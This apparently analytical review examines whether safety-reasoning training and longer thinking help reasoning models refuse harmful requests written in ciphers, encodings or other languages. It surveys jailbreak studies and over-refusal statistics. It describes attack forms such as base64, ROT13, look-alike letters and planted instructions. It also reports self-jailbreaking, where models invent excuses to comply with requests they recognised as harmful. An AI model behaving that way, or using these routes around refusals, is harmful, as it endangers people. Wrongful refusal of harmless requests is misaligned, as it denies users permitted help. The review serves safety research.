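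One of the system card's examples of a benign prompt asks the model to translate a question about building a bomb into Spanish. OpenAI counts a refusal here as over-refusal, much as Maskey and colleagues did when models declined to decode harmful text. A model that refused to translate dangerous sentences would fail by this standard even if it never helped anyone do harm.

The system card also has results for prompts that combine text with images, and they don't fit the Pareto claim. GPT-4o was safe on 99% of the harmful prompts but answered only 48% of the harmless ones, while o1 was safe on 96% of the harmful prompts and answered 96% of the harmless ones. OpenAI presents this as progress on over-refusal, and it is, but unsafe replies rose from 1% to 4%. GPT-4o's higher safety score may have come largely from refusing images of all kinds, so results on harmful prompts alone can't show that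 it was better at judging them. The same problem can arise with encodings, or any other input that safety training covers thinly. XSTest results can't resolve this for base64, because a model may answer harmless questions in English and still refuse everything in base64.

A comparison between o1 and GPT-4o also doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons before it answers, and the two models' training differed in other ways. OpenAI says o1 also inherited earlier safety measures, including training to refuse harmful requests, and learned to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over those of developers and users. Any of these could have contributed to o1's higher scores.

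### What a StrongREJECT score can hide

StrongREJECT is the more relevant test for ciphers. Its instructions for human graders cover replies in base64, so encodings are probably among its attacks. OpenAI reports a demanding version of the score, called goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model's replies are under the 10% of attack techniques that work best against it for each harmful request. An attacker will keep trying until something works, so this is more realistic than an average over all attacks, most of which may fail.

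Scoring a model only on the attacks that work best against it has a serious drawback for studying encodings, because the score can rise even as the model fulfils more harmful requests written in ciphers. Suppose a test has 40 attack techniques, including three ciphers, and the score for each request is the average over the four most successful techniques, with safe replies counted as 1 and harmful ones as 0. An older model can't read any of the ciphers but gives in to eight kinds of role play, so its four worst results are all 0 and it scores 0. A newer model refuses all the role play but reads the three ciphers and fulfils the requests. Its four worst results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it scores 0.25.

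In this example, the newer model scores higher overall even though its harmful compliance on ciphers rose from 0% to 100%. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that o1 behaved this way. But the overall score can rise whether behavior on encoded requests improves, worsens or stays the same, and readers would need separate scores for each encoding to know which happened. Even those scores wouldn't distinguish refusing a request from misreading it, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often the models read encoded requests correctly.

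The error bars on OpenAI's chart come from 1,000 bootstrap trials, in which new samples are repeatedly drawn from the results to estimate how much the score might vary from sample to sample. They don't show whether the attacks include enough ciphers or rare languages to support conclusions about them.

A more basic problem is that o1's scores may not show generalization, which means handling kinds of input that weren't in training. The announcement doesn't list the kinds of prompt in o1's safety data, and StrongREJECT uses attacks from the published literature, which OpenAI could have included in training. If o1 refused a harmful request in base64, it may have worked out that its rules applied, or it may have been trained on hundreds of similar examples. Either would make o1 safer against base64 requests, but only the first suggests that it would also refuse requests in a cipher it wasn't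 trained on.

### Withholding the encoded examples

The direct way to test whether deliberative alignment generalizes to encodings and other languages is to leave encoded and foreign-language prompts out of the safety data, keep the rest of training the same, and see whether the model refuses harmful requests of those kinds. Comparing its scores with those of a model trained on the full data shows how much the missing examples would have added. If the scores are about the same, the examples weren't needed.

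This design needs a third version, with no safety training, to show where the others started. OpenAI's method supplies one, since it begins with a model trained only for helpfulness. The share of the improvement that survives without the encoded examples is then

share kept = (score without encoded examples − score with no safety training) / (score with full safety data − score with no safety training)

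The next table also uses invented numbers. The score is the share of harmful requests written in a cipher that don't lead to a harmful answer.

| Invented case | No safety training | Encoded examples withheld | Full safety data | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the cipher well | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 90% |
| The model often misreads the cipher | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 50% |

In both cases, the version that never saw an encoded safety example scores 0.75 and the fully trained one scores 0.80. For the model that often misreads the cipher, most of the 0.75 comes from not understanding the requests, and safety training in plain English accounts for only half of the small improvement that was possible. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably still conclude that generalization was excellent.

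Even with all three versions, withholding safety data doesn't change the earlier training. Wei and colleagues think large models probably learn base64 in pretraining, and a fair test of generalization should leave that ability in place. But internet text also includes discussions of what chatbots should refuse, and quite possibly refusals in many languages. A model could learn something about when to refuse in Spanish from such text, and in the experiment this would look like generalization from English safety data. This should be less of a problem for Twi, because there is so little text in it.

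*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models trained with deliberative alignment to harmful tendencies that survive from the base model. If that is right, two developers could use the same safety data and get different results on the same cipher because one started with a less safe base model.

The helpfulness stage was trained "without any safety-relevant data", but that data may still have included ciphers. If it included many puzzles that required the model to decode a text and write out the solution, the habit of restating an encoded message in English would have come from there. Deliberative alignment would still account for the refusal that follows. But if another developer used the same safety data on a model without that practice, the model might follow base64 instructions directly, without reasoning about its rules.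 One could test this by comparing refusal rates between chains of thought that restate the request and those that don't.

Withholding data also can't show that the rules or the reasoning caused the generalization. Perhaps any safety training on such a capable model would carry over to ciphers. To test this, a developer would have to train the same starting model on the same prompts with labels alone, again without encoded examples, and compare the two models. If the model trained on labels did much worse, that would be strong evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

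### Attacks that predate the method

thezvi thinks that deliberative alignment works well for everyday refusals. Most of the jailbreaks he has seen would fail if a model stopped to ask whether the message looked like a jailbreak. But he objects that people designed the attacks in OpenAI's tests for models that don't deliberate. They exploit hasty answers, and a model that thinks first removes the weakness they depend on. He expects new attacks that target the chain of thought itself, and he adds that OpenAI is well aware of this.

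The objection seems right for ciphers. An attacker who knows that the model restates encoded requests in English will try something else, such as a cipher that the model can decode only with great effort, or wording that still seems innocent after decoding. Good results on base64 and ROT13 are little evidence that the model would refuse in either case. ROT13 is also an easy case, since it is well known and a model can undo it one letter at a time.

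The objection is much weaker for people who simply write in their own language. Someone who asks a question in Amharic isn't adapting to OpenAI's training methods, so a fixed set of well-translated requests, with harmless ones for comparison, can give a fairly lasting estimate of how a given model treats ordinary users. Ciphers, however, need new tests whenever models learn to read more of them.

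## Safety-reasoning training on open models

Outside researchers can't remove the encoded examples from o1's training data and retrain it, because OpenAI keeps the model's parameters and safety data private. They can run that kind of experiment on open models, which anyone can download, retrain and inspect, including the chain of thought. Since early 2025, several groups have trained open models to reason about safety in ways that resemble deliberative alignment. They report large gains in refusing harmful requests written in ordinary language, but few tested translations or altered spelling, and almost none tested true ciphers.

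### Reasoning without safety training

Many open reasoning models begin as chat models that already refuse harmful requests. Developers then train them to reason about mathematics, science or code, often without any safety examples. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach measured how this training affects refusal. They gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, in plain English, to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to the original models from which these were trained. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95%.

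A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, so even a mostly useless answer with one real detail counted. This strict threshold raises the absolute rates of harmful answers, but it doesn't explain the increase, because the same rule applied to the original models.

Yong and Bach call one cause of the increase self-jailbreaking, in which the model invents a justification for helping when the user has offered none. For example, a model asked to plan a theft writes in its chain of thought that theft is a serious crime, adds that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and then helps. Depending on the model, such reasoning accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so the rest must have other causes. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

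The excuses seem to affect the answer. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach stopped a model at the sentence containing the excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. Internal activity associated with complying grew stronger after the original sentence and activity associated with perceiving harm grew weaker, but neither changed much after the rewritten sentence. Artificially strengthening the harm-related activity after an excuse brought refusals back.

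These results are for requests in plain English, which the models had no trouble reading. One model, s1.1-7B, gave harmful answers to 80% of them. As with Mistral 7B, decoding a request wouldn't ensure refusal if the model hasn't been trained to judge which requests to refuse. But unlike Mistral 7B, s1.1-7B was built from a model that did refuse. The kind of training that helps a model work through a cipher step by step may also remove the refusals that decoding is supposed to trigger.

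The damage was easy to repair, at least for plain requests. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original model, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and its scores in mathematics and science held up. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. In about 37% of its safe answers, the retrained s1.1-7B still showed self-jailbreaking in its chain of thought before refusing.

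On WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests in many disguises, the two repaired models still gave harmful answers 19.7% and 24.6% of the time. Training on the full set of 1,000 safety examples instead of 50 gave about the same result (21.4%), and Yong and Bach conclude that the training needs disguised requests as well as plain ones. This is some evidence against the idea that a model that learns to reason about plain requests will also handle every other form, although WildJailbreak doesn't test ciphers and their evaluations were mainly in English.

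### What STAR-1 teaches

The safety examples in that repair came from STAR-1, a dataset that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built as an open counterpart to OpenAI's private data. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. They gave each request and the matching policy to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning. The researchers cut the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three to 1,000, keeping a mix of categories and sources.

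They fine-tuned five "R1-distilled" models on the 1,000 examples. DeepSeek had trained these smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning. Averaged over four safety tests, the share of safe answers rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest (32 billion). Scores on general reasoning hardly changed.

They also trained some models on the same examples with the reasoning removed, leaving only requests and answers. OpenAI's results lack this comparison with label-only training.

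| Starting model | Safe answers before | After training on answers only | After training on reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 89.5% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary Llama 8B | 85.0% | 97.7% | 91.4% |

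For reasoning models, the reasoning examples made a large difference at 1.5 billion parameters and a small one at 8 billion. For ordinary chat models, training on answers alone worked slightly better. The comparison may be a little unfair to the answer-only data, because that data gives reasoning models no practice in thinking about safety before they answer.

*SaRO* (2025) found more favorable results for reasoning, starting from versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B that had no safety training. The training data combined 8,000 general examples with 2,505 on safety, again with or without reasoning. Llama gave harmful answers on WildJailbreak 23.4% of the time when trained with reasoning, compared with 39.8% without it, and Qwen did so 27.2% of the time, compared with 32.2%. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, were also lower with reasoning, at 7.8%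 compared with 14.6% for Llama and 3.7% compared with 9.6% for Qwen. A second training stage rewarded the models for raising safety concerns early in their reasoning, and brought harmful answers on WildJailbreak below 14% for both.

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. The ordinary chat models in the STAR-1 experiment already refused most harmful requests, so reasoning had less room to improve their refusals and could disrupt ones that already worked. The *SaRO* models had to learn refusal from the new data. OpenAI also started from a model without safety training, so *SaRO* is closer to OpenAI's experiment, and it supports OpenAI's explanation. However, the main experiments in *SaRO* don't include a cipher.

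Asking a model to reason about safety without training it to didn't work reliably. *SaRO* tested ordinary chat models with an instruction to think through the safety policy before answering. With the instruction, Llama 3 8B refused 22.2% of harmless questions, up from 15.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers 61.5% of the time under one automated attack, up from 47.7%.

Models trained on STAR-1 do better on safety than on answering harmless requests. They answered only 68.9% of the harmless questions on XSTest, averaged over two models, while OpenAI reports 94% for o1. Adding 915 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the share of safe answers from 94.0% to 90.3%. OpenAI may have scored XSTest differently, but the gap is large enough to doubt that STAR-1 reproduces o1's combination of safety and helpfulness.

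STAR-1's scores of 99% or 100% on StrongREJECT come from a different test than the one OpenAI used. OpenAI combined the harmful requests with known attacks, while the STAR-1 evaluation used the 313 requests as written. None of the STAR-1 tests contained encoded requests.

### Harm that the model restates and then ignores

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines where models trained on STAR-1 go wrong. R1-distilled models usually begin by restating the request, and the next sentence tends to show whether they will refuse. A model that calls the request concerning will probably refuse, and one that starts planning an answer will probably comply. In 30 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1, every chain of thought contained both a restatement and a sentence that indicated the outcome.

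The researchers then collected 148 restatements from cases in which this model had given harmful answers to disguised requests. They showed the model only its own restatement and asked whether the request was safe. It answered "unsafe" 80.4% of the time. So the model had often written enough to recognize the harm, but gave a harmful answer anyway.

This bears directly on explicit decoding, whose purpose is to produce such a restatement. But the 80.4% is probably too high. All 148 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, and models trained on STAR-1 lean towards refusing. GPT-4o judged only 59.9% of the same restatements unsafe, which suggests that many of them weren't clear.

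*SafeKey* adds two exercises to STAR-1 training. In one, the model writes the sentence after the restatement with the original request hidden, so it must rely on the restatement. The other trains the model's internal activity before that sentence to indicate whether the request is harmful. Across six safety tests, the average rate of seriously harmful answers fell from 25.6% with ordinary STAR-1 training to 17.8% for a 7B-parameter model, and from 17.6% to 11.1% for a 14B one. Part of the drop came from general caution, since the 7B model also answered fewer harmless XSTest questions (70.4%, down from 77.2% with ordinary STAR-1 training and 94.4% before any safety training).

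Hiding the original request seems well suited to ciphers, because a model that judges only the decoded text should treat a request in ROT13 like the same request in English. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. Hiding the request might also make misreadings harder to catch, because it teaches the model to rely on its restatement.

A model could give a harmful answer to an encoded request because its reasoning failed to identify the risk, or it could identify the risk and still answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* treats these as separate faults and corrects them with different training examples. The new reasoning has to point out the risk in the first case and change how the model responds to a risk it has already described in the second. Researchers studying ciphers would need to read a model's chains of thought to know which correction it needs.

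### The tests that come closest to ciphers

One experiment superficially resembles the withheld-data test that OpenAI didn't publish. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 undisguised harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. They trained one version of each model to refuse directly and another on reasoning that GPT-4o had written while following a set of guidelines. They deleted the guidelines from the training examples, much as OpenAI deletes its rules, and kept all disguised requests for testing.

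On the Self Cipher test, the directly trained models gave harmful answers 58% (8B) and 94.5% (70B) of the time. For both reasoning models, the rate was 0%. With only 800 harmful requests in its training data, the larger reasoning model gave harmful answers 18.5% of the time, so the amount of data also mattered.

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), which introduced Self Cipher, describes it as role play and examples in natural language, so despite its name, the model has nothing to decode. The result is good evidence that training on plain requests can carry over to an unfamiliar framing, but it provides very little evidence about base64 or ROT13, where a model first has to decode the text.

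Wang and colleagues believe that the directly trained models already had the knowledge to refuse but failed to use it. Their evidence is that the 8B model's rate of harmful answers on Self Cipher fell from 58% to 16.5% when they sampled 64 answers to each request and counted only the best. This is weak evidence, because a model that refused at random 3% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 tries for about 86% of requests (1 − 0.97^64), even with no ability to understand them.

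Experiments that removed parts of the method are more informative. On one set of role-play attacks, reasoning alone hardly helped (30% harmful answers, compared with 31.5% for direct refusal). Having the model review its reasoning and score its own safety brought the rate to 11%, and making the final answer follow the score brought it to 4.5%. Without that last step, a model could recognize the problem and still not act on it, as the self-jailbreaking models did. One model gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then produced the harmful answer.

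*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) contains a better test of unfamiliar text. The study trained chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on a large set of harmless requests and about 5,000 harmful ones, including versions in slang, unusual dialects and persuasive wording. Each training answer summarizes what the user wants, says whether this falls into a harmful category, and then refuses or helps. The tests included English with altered spelling and translations into five languages, two kinds of rewriting not used in training.

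The study left out base64 and another computer encoding because the models mostly responded to them with nonsense. The most thorough test of unfamiliar text in this group of studies therefore includes no results on true encodings.

The next table gives the share of harmful answers from the Llama model, with its accuracy on school mathematics problems in the last row.

| Test | Original model | Full training | Reasoning left out | Harmless examples left out |
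|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Chinese | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Marathi | 22% | 5% | 12% | 0% |
| Tamil | 34% | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| Malayalam | 38% | 3% | 25% | 0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 86% | 85% | 85% | 0% |

For the three Indian languages, training without reasoning removed less than half of the harmful answers, and training with reasoning removed most of them. The opening summary may well work as a translation, since the model learned to write it from English examples. This result is the best evidence in these studies that restating a request helps refusal carry over to another language. Reasoning had a smaller advantage on Mistral. In Malayalam, harmful answers fell from 55% to 11% without reasoning and to 0% with it, while in Tamil they fell from 26% to 1% without reasoning and to 0% with it. For misspelled and otherwise altered English, reasoning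 added little on either model, because training without it had already cut the rate to 1–8%.

The last column shows why these numbers need a check on harmless requests. The model trained without harmless examples gave no harmful answers in any of the five languages, but it also solved no mathematics problems, because it had learned to refuse everything. The fully trained model clearly didn't refuse everything in English. The translation tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether it would answer a harmless question in Malayalam.

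The newer recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) calls for decoding more directly. Its template for writing examples has the model first state what the user is really asking for, recovering the real intent of "templated / coded / manipulative prompts", and then consider what would happen if it answered. "Coded" could mean ciphers or just euphemisms, but a developer could easily add ROT13 messages to such examples, or leave them out to test whether the training generalizes to them.

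Other work suggests that safety-reasoning training has limits. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a reasoning model writes its own safety guideline from a small set of labeled examples, then learns to follow the guideline without being shown it. This improved the balance between safety and over-refusal, but the gains were specific to the task, and attacks adapted to the model still succeeded.

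### Harmless requests in the same form

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a check that most of these studies lack, giving four open chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The models saw the requests first in plain text and then with letters replaced by look-alike characters from other alphabets. All four could read most of the altered text. None could read base64, which fits the decision to leave it out of the study with Llama and Mistral.

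In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were written with look-alike letters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the altered harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. The results for harmful requests alone would make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen, even though it refused harmless requests just as often as harmful ones. On two of the four models, the main cause was the instructions added around the request to explain that the text is encoded, rather than the look-alike letters.

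The same group tested one family of models across a published series of post-training stages. The harm gap, their term for the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, grew from 20 to 46 percentage points on altered text and from 55 to 80 points on plain text, so altered text stayed about as far behind. Over the same stages, refusal of altered harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. Judged by that rate alone, the model would have seemed to make no progress or decline slightly, although it had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

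The study gives a baseline that safety-reasoning training would have to beat, though its models weren't reasoning models and their post-training wasn't deliberative alignment. If safety-reasoning training helps a model judge the decoded request, the harm gap on encoded text should move closer to the gap on plain text.

### What survives from the original model

Training on safety reasoning may also leave old behavior in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* used the 41,000 requests from which STAR-1's thousand were chosen. Seven reasoning models wrote the examples used to train six smaller chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Using a larger reasoning model as the teacher didn't reliably make the chat model safer.

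The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity was closer to that of the original model, before the safety-reasoning training. The researchers conclude that the unsafe behavior comes from the original model, which the training suppressed but did not fully replace.

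The paper's remedy uses this difference. The student model generates eight answers, and the system picks the one whose internal activity is least like the original model's. On three safety tests, this lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. The method still worked after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The paper calls the loss of general ability minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, which seem like substantial losses. The method also requires generating eight answers for every one it uses.

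The link between harmful answers and the original model is plausible, but the setup partly creates it. The training taught the students to refuse, so a refusal will naturally resemble the original model less than a harmful answer does. The remedy might therefore also favor refusals of harmless questions, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge would only partly reveal this. OpenAI's setup also differs because a strong reasoning model wrote examples for its own training, not for a weaker student.

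If the finding holds more widely, models may be most likely to fall back on their old behavior when requests are encoded, because encoded requests look least like the training examples. This is a guess, since the tests covered jailbreaks in general and had no separate category for encodings.

### Deliberation without written reasoning

The studies so far assume that a model should write down its safety reasoning. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that visible reasoning can leak harmful details and show attackers how the model makes its decisions. Their method instead makes small changes to the model's parameters, layer by layer, to imitate the effect of written safety reasoning, so the model can reach a safe conclusion without writing any reasoning first. They report a 43% lower rate of successful attacks than with strong competing methods.

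So a model can apparently gain much of the benefit of safety reasoning without writing it out, at least for jailbreaks in general. The 43% figure doesn't separate encoded requests from other attacks. In o1's ROT13 example, the written reasoning decoded the message and then judged it. Training may move the judging into the parameters, but a model that has to decode letter by letter still needs somewhere to do the decoding. A language the model reads fluently needs no decoding, so the method might work better for Swahili than for ROT13.

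Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether written reasoning has much effect on a model's decision to refuse, even when the model produces it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four open reasoning models at the first token of their thinking. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested several kinds of safety training and found that these mostly made models refuse more requests of all kinds without making them deliberate more. The drop in STAR-1's and SafeKey's XSTest scores is consistent with this finding, but the *SaRO* result is not, because reasoning there reduced both harmful answers and wrongful refusals compared with answer-only training.

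An early decision is unsurprising for a plain-language request, because the model has processed the request before it starts reasoning. If the model can decode a cipher only by writing out the letters, it hasn't decoded the request at that point. If the same classifier could still predict refusal then, the model would be responding to the encoding rather than to the content of the request.

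## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Varying how long a model thinks tests the effect of thinking before an answer more directly than training it on safety reasoning does, because training also changes the model. If thinking helps a model decode a request and recognize the harm, longer thinking should make it refuse encoded requests more reliably. None of the main studies of thinking time reports separate results for encodings or low-resource languages, so we can only infer how their findings apply to such requests.

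The studies also lengthen thinking in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three methods: extending one line of reasoning, sampling several complete answers and combining them, and searching over partial answers. It warns that treating these as a single "budget" makes studies hard to compare. Most of the experiments below change the length of a single chain of thought. OpenAI did this by asking its models for more effort, while the studies of open models cut the reasoning short or forced it to continue. Forced thinking may well be less useful than thinking a model has learned to do.

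### More thinking time for o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. Most tasks had one clearly correct outcome. In the simplest, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker could fill with anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. In another task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained planted instructions.

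On these unambiguous tasks, attackers who put in more effort succeeded more often. But at any given level of effort, their success rate usually fell towards zero as the model thought longer.

Results for harmful requests were mixed. An automated attacker that could reword a request up to 25 times needed only a few attempts to succeed, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to weak defenses. For example, a general answer about plagiarism may break no rule, but the automatic grader could count it as a failure because it compared the answer with the original request for help with cheating. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the test can't show whether thinking helped.

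Once decoded, a clearly forbidden request is as clear as it was in plain English, so it is more like the unambiguous tasks than the reworded requests. A borderline request is still borderline after decoding, and more thinking may not settle whether the model should refuse it.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. When the researchers tried each successful prompt on the other levels, it worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The design may exaggerate this gap, because every prompt retried at the lowest level had already worked at a higher one, while every prompt retried at the highest had worked at a lower one. Still, the testers were trying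 to make the model violate OpenAI's real policies on subjects such as self-harm and extremism, so the benefit of thinking doesn't seem limited to arithmetic.

The one test that probably included encodings used StrongREJECT, with 60 harmful requests and 35 known attacks. The models' scores rose almost steadily with thinking time. But the test used the same worst-case metric that OpenAI reported for o1, so the rise doesn't show whether the models handled encodings any better.

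### Four conditions for safe behavior

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model needs to meet to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. A safety specification exists that settles what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification.
4. The model can apply it to particular cases, including ones unlike its training data.

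The researchers' experiments show that thinking time helps a model apply the specification, but the researchers make no claim about the other conditions. They compare the specification to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it doesn't make a vague law clear.

Refusing a harmful request in ROT13 falls under the last condition, because the rules are the same as in English and only the form is unfamiliar. The results therefore give some indirect support to OpenAI's claim about generalization. However, the model has to decode the request as well as judge it, and better decoding alone can lead to more harmful answers.

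### Why a little more thinking can help the attacker

In some of the arithmetic tests, the attack success rate rose and then fell as o1-mini was given more time to think. With very little thinking, the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted, such as solving the problem and then multiplying the answer by seven. With slightly more thinking it could, so the success rate rose. With much more, it followed the original instruction to ignore the marked text, and the success rate fell towards zero.

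Requests in a cipher could show the same rise and fall, because a model has to read a request before it can fulfil it. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests the model can read times the share of those it fulfils, so it rises as long as the first share grows proportionally faster than the second shrinks. A study of only two levels of thinking could therefore find that thinking helps or that it hurts, depending on which two were compared. The later fall might also not happen, because many safety rules are less clear than the rule in the arithmetic tests, which was stated in the prompt and had only one reasonable interpretation.

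Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than in cases with thinking of median length. These long chains of thought often went in unproductive loops. The length may not have caused the failures, since difficult cases probably take longer and also go wrong more often. But a model working through a laborious cipher could spend most of its thinking on decoding and little on judging the request. *RAPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, spent a larger share of its thinking on safety when it refused than when it gave in to an attack. This doesn't show that thinking about safety caused the refusals, because a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

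### Thinking limits on smaller models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set thinking limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When a model reached its limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for a final answer. If a model stopped reasoning early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

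More thinking clearly helped with two kinds of attack. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Thinking time made little difference on 450 harmful requests that were not encoded, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them however long it thought.

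Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for more thinking to help. Another possible reason is that the prompts for the other two attacks stated the rule the model should follow, while for harmful requests the model had to rely on its training. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the study found only minor changes across the 12 models, two of which had learned safety rules from the STAR-1 dataset. The result doesn't rule out a benefit for ciphers, because a plain request needs no decoding.

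When the reasoning itself counts as output, longer thinking instead made models less robust. Wu and colleagues checked whether the chains of thought contained harmful or secret material, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, robustness to planted instructions in an R1-distilled model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% with the shortest thinking to below 20% with the longest. For harmful requests, the models' robustness dropped by 20% to 40%.

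A simple calculation shows why. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If each token independently had a 0.0001 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Real models may not behave this way, because the chance per token may fall once a model has decided to refuse.

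The reversal matters when people can read the reasoning, as they can with open models, but it doesn't mean that the final answers got worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the reasoning, although participants in a public contest extracted some of o1's. When a request is encoded, explicit decoding puts the harmful question into the chain of thought, so a strict judge grading the reasoning might count the decoding itself as a failure. But the user wrote the question and learns nothing from seeing it again, unless the reasoning goes on to answer it.

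### No thinking, short thinking and long thinking

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters in four settings. For no thinking, they gave the model an empty chain of thought. For short thinking, they supplied one sentence saying, in effect, that the model could answer without much thought. For extended thinking, they kept the model thinking until it had tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens. In the fourth setting, the model thought as it normally would. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated safe.

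| Model | Test | Normal | None | Short | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | StrongREJECT | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 7B | StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 70B | StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 70B | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

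The models were safest without thinking and least safe with their normal amount of it, so safety doesn't steadily rise or fall as thinking gets longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that extended thinking gives a model more chances to reflect on reasoning that was leading to an unsafe answer.

Responses without thinking were rated safer partly because the ratings covered the reasoning as well as the answer. In a separate analysis of the R1 models on StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Removing the reasoning would make those responses count as safe without changing any answers. But another 36.5% had unsafe answers, and nearly all of the StrongREJECT responses without thinking were safe, so the answers must have improved too.

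All of these requests were in English. If a model can decode a cipher only step by step, turning thinking off would probably make the model look even safer, because it couldn't read the request. It would also fail on harmless messages in the same cipher.

Ri and colleagues gave four open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, with thinking on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where it changed, three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. So thinking mostly changed how willing the models were to help, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Forcing them to think past their natural stopping point changed little. Neither of the harmful sets was designed to test encodings.

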